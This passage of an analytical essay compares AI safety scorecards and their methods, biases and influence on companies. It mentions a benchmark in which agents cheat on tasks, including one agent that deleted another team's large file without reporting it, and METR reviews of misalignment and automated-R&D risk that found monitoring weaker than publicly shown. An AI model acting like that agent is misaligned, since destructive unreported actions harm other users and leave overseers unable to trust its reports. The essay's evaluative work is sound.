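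SaferAI released ratings by the new method in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that scores on each criterion ran from 0 per cent, if a company's framework did not mention it, to 100 per cent, for exemplary implementation. SaferAI updated the ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores below come from the study by Stelling and colleagues, which explains the method in detail but covers older frameworks, including a version of Anthropic's that the company replaced in February 2026.

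The researchers drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to something it has only said it may consider.

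The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and calculated a score for each of four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent, for an overall score of 34 per cent.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
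| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
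| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These percentages are low on a scale where 100 per cent is deliberately set far above current industry practice. A more useful comparison is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. That score is 51 per cent, almost three times the median of 18 per cent, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything. The ceiling is highest in governance, at 75 per cent, and lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 28 per cent, where there is much less to copy. No company scored more than 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

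Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published a score, quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that objects to its score can find the relevant passage, but it can't do the same for an individual reviewer's grade in the Index. The scores still depend on judgement, and the researchers admit that reasonable people might disagree on whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 per cent.

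SaferAI also had a conflict of interest in scoring G42, because it had helped write that AI company's framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses the conflict in its footnotes, and readers can check the reasoning behind G42's scores, but it would have been better if someone else had scored that framework.

A framework can also earn a high score without making anything safer. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a company has described a process, not how good the process is. A company could get full credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for making promises it then breaks. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Conversely, a company with careful but unpublished procedures would score too low. The researchers say outsiders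 cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

### AI Lab Watch

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions he thought AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks, then scored companies on how fully they had taken them. He launched the site on his own, without funding or institutional backing, and rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. Readers can click on a score to see the information behind it.

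In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard site mostly as "a collection of information". When a reader asked why it had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader asked what a score of 37 or 50 per cent meant, and nobody in the discussion answered.

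That question is hard to answer for any of the scorecards, but SaferAI at least defines its levels and the Index describes its letter grades. Stein-Perlman's percentages are best read as one informed person's view of how companies compare. Others have quoted them without his reservations. Stelling and colleagues, for instance, compare their own scores with his overall scores of 20 per cent for Google DeepMind and 5 per cent for Meta.

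As of July 2026, the site's last update was on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Several companies have replaced their safety frameworks since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Shared evidence

Some of Stein-Perlman's work nevertheless contributes to current grades. For its indicator on technical safety research, the institute took his list of companies' publications, which ran to July 2025, extended it to the end of May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. The list now has 46 entries for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four. OpenAI got a better grade for existential safety than Google DeepMind despite having fewer entries, so the reviewers did not simply follow the count. But they started from a list that reflects one person's view of which research helps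 to avert large-scale risks.

The Index draws more heavily on SaferAI. Its four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence it had collected. The institute's own panel did all the scoring. SaferAI's researchers, in turn, cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of its framework but removed from the final version.

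In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI's latest ratings resembled the findings of its own new Index, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The two scorecards still have different judges in 2026, so a similar result would be some evidence for the ranking. It would not be two independent confirmations, however, because if SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, the Index's reviewers could easily miss it too.

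The scorecards share evidence but still disagree on some rankings. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while both the Index and AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to SaferAI's narrower scope. Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas the other two scorecards also credit things like safety research. Scope can't fully explain the Index's ranking, because its reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead on safety frameworks alone, with a C to Meta's C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the disagreement with SaferAI could come from the new texts as well as from the reviewers.

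## Are AI scorecards shadow accounts, and have they moved companies?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently, partly because they compile different kinds of account. The Future of Life Institute compares its Index with other studies of AI companies, such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, and does not describe it in accounting terms. The accounting labels are therefore an outside interpretation, but they help show what each scorecard's evidence can support.

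SaferAI's ratings come closest to a silent account, because its researchers score only what companies have written in their own safety frameworks. Unlike Gray, who left readers to judge Glaxo's passages, SaferAI judges the frameworks itself. Adams also judged Alpha's reports, but she had outside evidence of what Alpha had done.

The Index is closer to a shadow account, because it sets companies' documents beside outside evidence. Its reviewers look for gaps between what companies say and what they do, much as Adams did. For example, they contrasted the public warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's political conduct, and described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy". AI Lab Watch is more like the Index than like SaferAI's ratings, since Stein-Perlman scored companies on actions as well as promises.

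The institute's survey doesn't fit the definition of a shadow account, because the answers come from the companies. It is more like Social Audit's requests for cooperation in the 1970s. Companies have a reason to flatter themselves, but some answers are unflattering. OpenAI, for instance, said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

### Is the Index systematic or partisan?

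Most of the Index looks like a systematic account. The institute collects evidence on the same indicators for every company, publishes it and recommends reforms that each company could make by itself. For example, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

But the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States in February 2026, and one of its indicators covers how companies lobby on AI safety laws. When it released the July grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also noted that several reviewers already had serious concerns about advanced AI.

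The indicator on the October 2025 superintelligence statement is the most partisan part of the Index. It lets companies earn credit for supporting the institute's own campaign. The institute lists the statement among its projects, and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that it had enlisted signatories as varied as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. In its definition of the indicator, the institute describes the statement only as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and does not mention that it organised the letter.

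The institute justifies the indicator by saying that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. An endorsement may also show whether executives who warn of catastrophe would accept a limit on the systems they warn about. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but the institute could have declared its interest and put the indicator under existential safety instead of information sharing.

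Giving credit for answering the survey is easier to defend. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which companies often keep private, and a company that refuses to answer is withholding information. The objection is that the institute decides which questions a responsible company ought to answer, and a company might reasonably prefer to answer a regulator.

These two indicators can matter when a company is near a grade boundary. The domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, so if reviewers weighted its ten indicators equally, each would count for one sixtieth. Full credit instead of none on one indicator would then add 4.0 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points. That would raise xAI from an F to a D- if it answered the survey, or OpenAI from a C to a C+ if it endorsed the statement.

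The reviewers seem to have given both indicators little weight. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. The Index therefore seems to be a mainly systematic account by an organisation with a cause. That description would also fit ASH's first accounts of BAT.

### Where the likeness weakens

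The scorecards have less in common with counter accounts that give a voice to people who have suffered harm. Friends of the Earth filled most of its report on Shell with the stories of communities near Shell's operations. AI researchers and governance experts write the scorecards. The Index includes lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for a relative's suicide, but the families do not choose the indicators or give grades. If they did, they might care more about how a company treats people who complain than about its published research.

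Much of the harm that concerns the scorecards' makers has also not happened yet. Adams could compare Alpha's reports with outside information about the same years, but nobody can compare a plan for controlling a future AI system with that system's behaviour, so reviewers have to judge whether the preparations look adequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. If she is right, experts with complete access to a company's tests could still disagree about the grade.

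Unlike a report on a single company, a ranking also has a winner that can advertise the result. Reviewers for the Index worried about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The institute's absolute grading scale reduces this problem, because Anthropic cannot cite its first place without inviting questions about its C+. But a company that mainly wants to stay first only has to beat the runner-up.

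### Evidence from inside companies

The scorecards rely mostly on public evidence, and METR's recent work suggests that this can make a company look better than it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). They worked from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

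Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Internal monitoring is one of the Index's indicators for existential safety, but the Index's reviewers had no access to those examples.

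Jurkovic and colleagues gave up some independence in return for access. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and they report that its comments changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Even so, readers have to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

Anthropic has since offered METR more freedom. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. They would get company hardware and office space, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This makes the evidence much better, though working in Anthropic's offices every day could lead to a subtler kind of capture.

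In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI systems might take over research and development. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

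These reviews resemble the assurance statements that Owen and O'Dwyer distrusted, because the reviewers need the company's permission to see the evidence. Unlike many assurance firms, however, METR has publicly rejected an argument made by a company that shares its files. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of METR's updated review. Such a revision would show a more direct effect on a company's own account than a change in grade can.

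Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that build them. Companies have to invite this kind of review, whereas the Future of Life Institute could grade xAI and Mistral without their cooperation.

### Tests of individual models

Gray Swan, a security start-up, avoids much of this problem by testing the models itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted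 a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal gives 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average of the three, 29.8 per cent, doesn't describe any of them well. A single grade for Google DeepMind has the same defect. A business choosing between Neon and Flash would learn nothing useful from the company's C for current harms.

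Gray Swan assesses the model, so its account leaves out company matters, such as who can stop a release or what happens to employees who raise concerns. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the test harder to game but prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair.

### What changed between editions

Companies answer the institute's survey only because the Index exists, so their participation is the clearest sign that it influences them. Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first, and that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He chairs the institute, so he has a stake in the claim, and the article includes no confirmation from a company.

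Participation has also stopped growing. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute celebrated answers from five of the eight companies it graded that December. In 2026, five of nine answered. Meta joined, but xAI, which had always answered before, did not respond.

Kulp reported that Tegmark gave Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as his example of a company improving. The survey could plausibly have had this effect, since so much of it is about whistleblowing. By July 2026, however, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed some details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

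The overall grades give little sign of a general improvement.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (1st) | C+ (1st) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2nd) | C (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | C (3rd) | C (3rd) |
| xAI | D (4th) | F (7th) |
| Z.ai | D (5th) | D- (5th) |
| Meta | D (6th) | D+ (4th) |
| DeepSeek | D (7th) | F (8th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (8th) | D- (6th) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (9th) |

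Meta's rise of two places exaggerates its progress. Its grade improved by one step, and the two companies it overtook, xAI and Z.ai, both got lower grades than before. Alibaba Cloud also rose two places, though its grade did not change.

Meta had nevertheless made real changes. It had published a more detailed safety framework, tested its models more widely and promised to publish a specification of how they should behave, which the Index grades. The institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after a leadership reshuffle, and the new leaders may explain these changes better than a desire for a higher grade.

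The two editions are also not strictly comparable. The institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the domain on current harms. It also added a reviewer, Robert Trager. An extra 0.12 points in any one domain would have kept OpenAI at its old grade of C+. The new indicators alone could have lowered its current harms score by that much.

Companies' retreat from promises to pause is stronger evidence against the scorecards' influence. All four companies that backed away from those promises answered the 2026 survey. One of them, Anthropic, kept its C+ and first place after it replaced binding commitments in February 2026 with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

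Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a slowdown or pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. A low grade cannot bring about such an agreement. The banks that adopted the Equator Principles could pressure others through the deals they financed together, but AI companies mostly compete with one another, and each has reason to fear that its rivals will carry on.

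### How companies responded

Mistral came last and objected to the method. It told Axios that the Index penalises open models such as its own, whose users can decide how to deploy them and add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by further training. But it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, despite promising one at the Seoul summit. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher.

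OpenAI's treatment of its critics in 2025 was more aggressive. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company. They included the Future of Life Institute, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Another was the Midas Project, a non-profit with one employee that had produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page external account. The Decoder reported that OpenAI demanded communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

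The non-profits considered the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI issued them as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk and suggested that the groups had connections to him. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played them down as routine fact-finding (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). The reports do not link the subpoenas to the Index's grades, so they are poor evidence that the grades worried OpenAI. But they show that criticising a large AI company can be expensive, particularly for an organisation with a single employee.

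The subpoenas also raise a possible conflict of interest for the Index, because one went to Encode, whose founder and president, Sneha Revanur, is on the grading panel. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Revanur may well have graded OpenAI fairly, but outsiders cannot see her grades to check.

### The part played by new laws

New laws push companies towards some of the same disclosures as the scorecards, so it is hard to isolate the scorecards' influence. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories have 2 to 15 days to report an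 incident, depending on its severity, and must describe how they intend their models to behave.

Some changes clearly respond to the law. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company will detect and report incidents under California's law and the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

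Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also got poor grades in December 2025, but by July 2026 they had not published a framework. The contrast suggests that laws matter more than grades, though it is far from a controlled experiment. The five companies with frameworks had published versions before SB 53 took effect, and Chinese regulators rely more on binding rules and technical standards than on voluntary commitments.

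Laws cannot explain every improvement, and they may have encouraged some of the retreat. California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to replace firm promises to pause with vague ones, although several of the revised promises refer to competitors' behaviour instead.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute also added provisions from three new laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, to the reviewers' grading sheets as points of reference, so a company could raise its grade just by obeying the law. The Illinois law also requires independent audits, which could supply some of the verified evidence that the scorecards lack.
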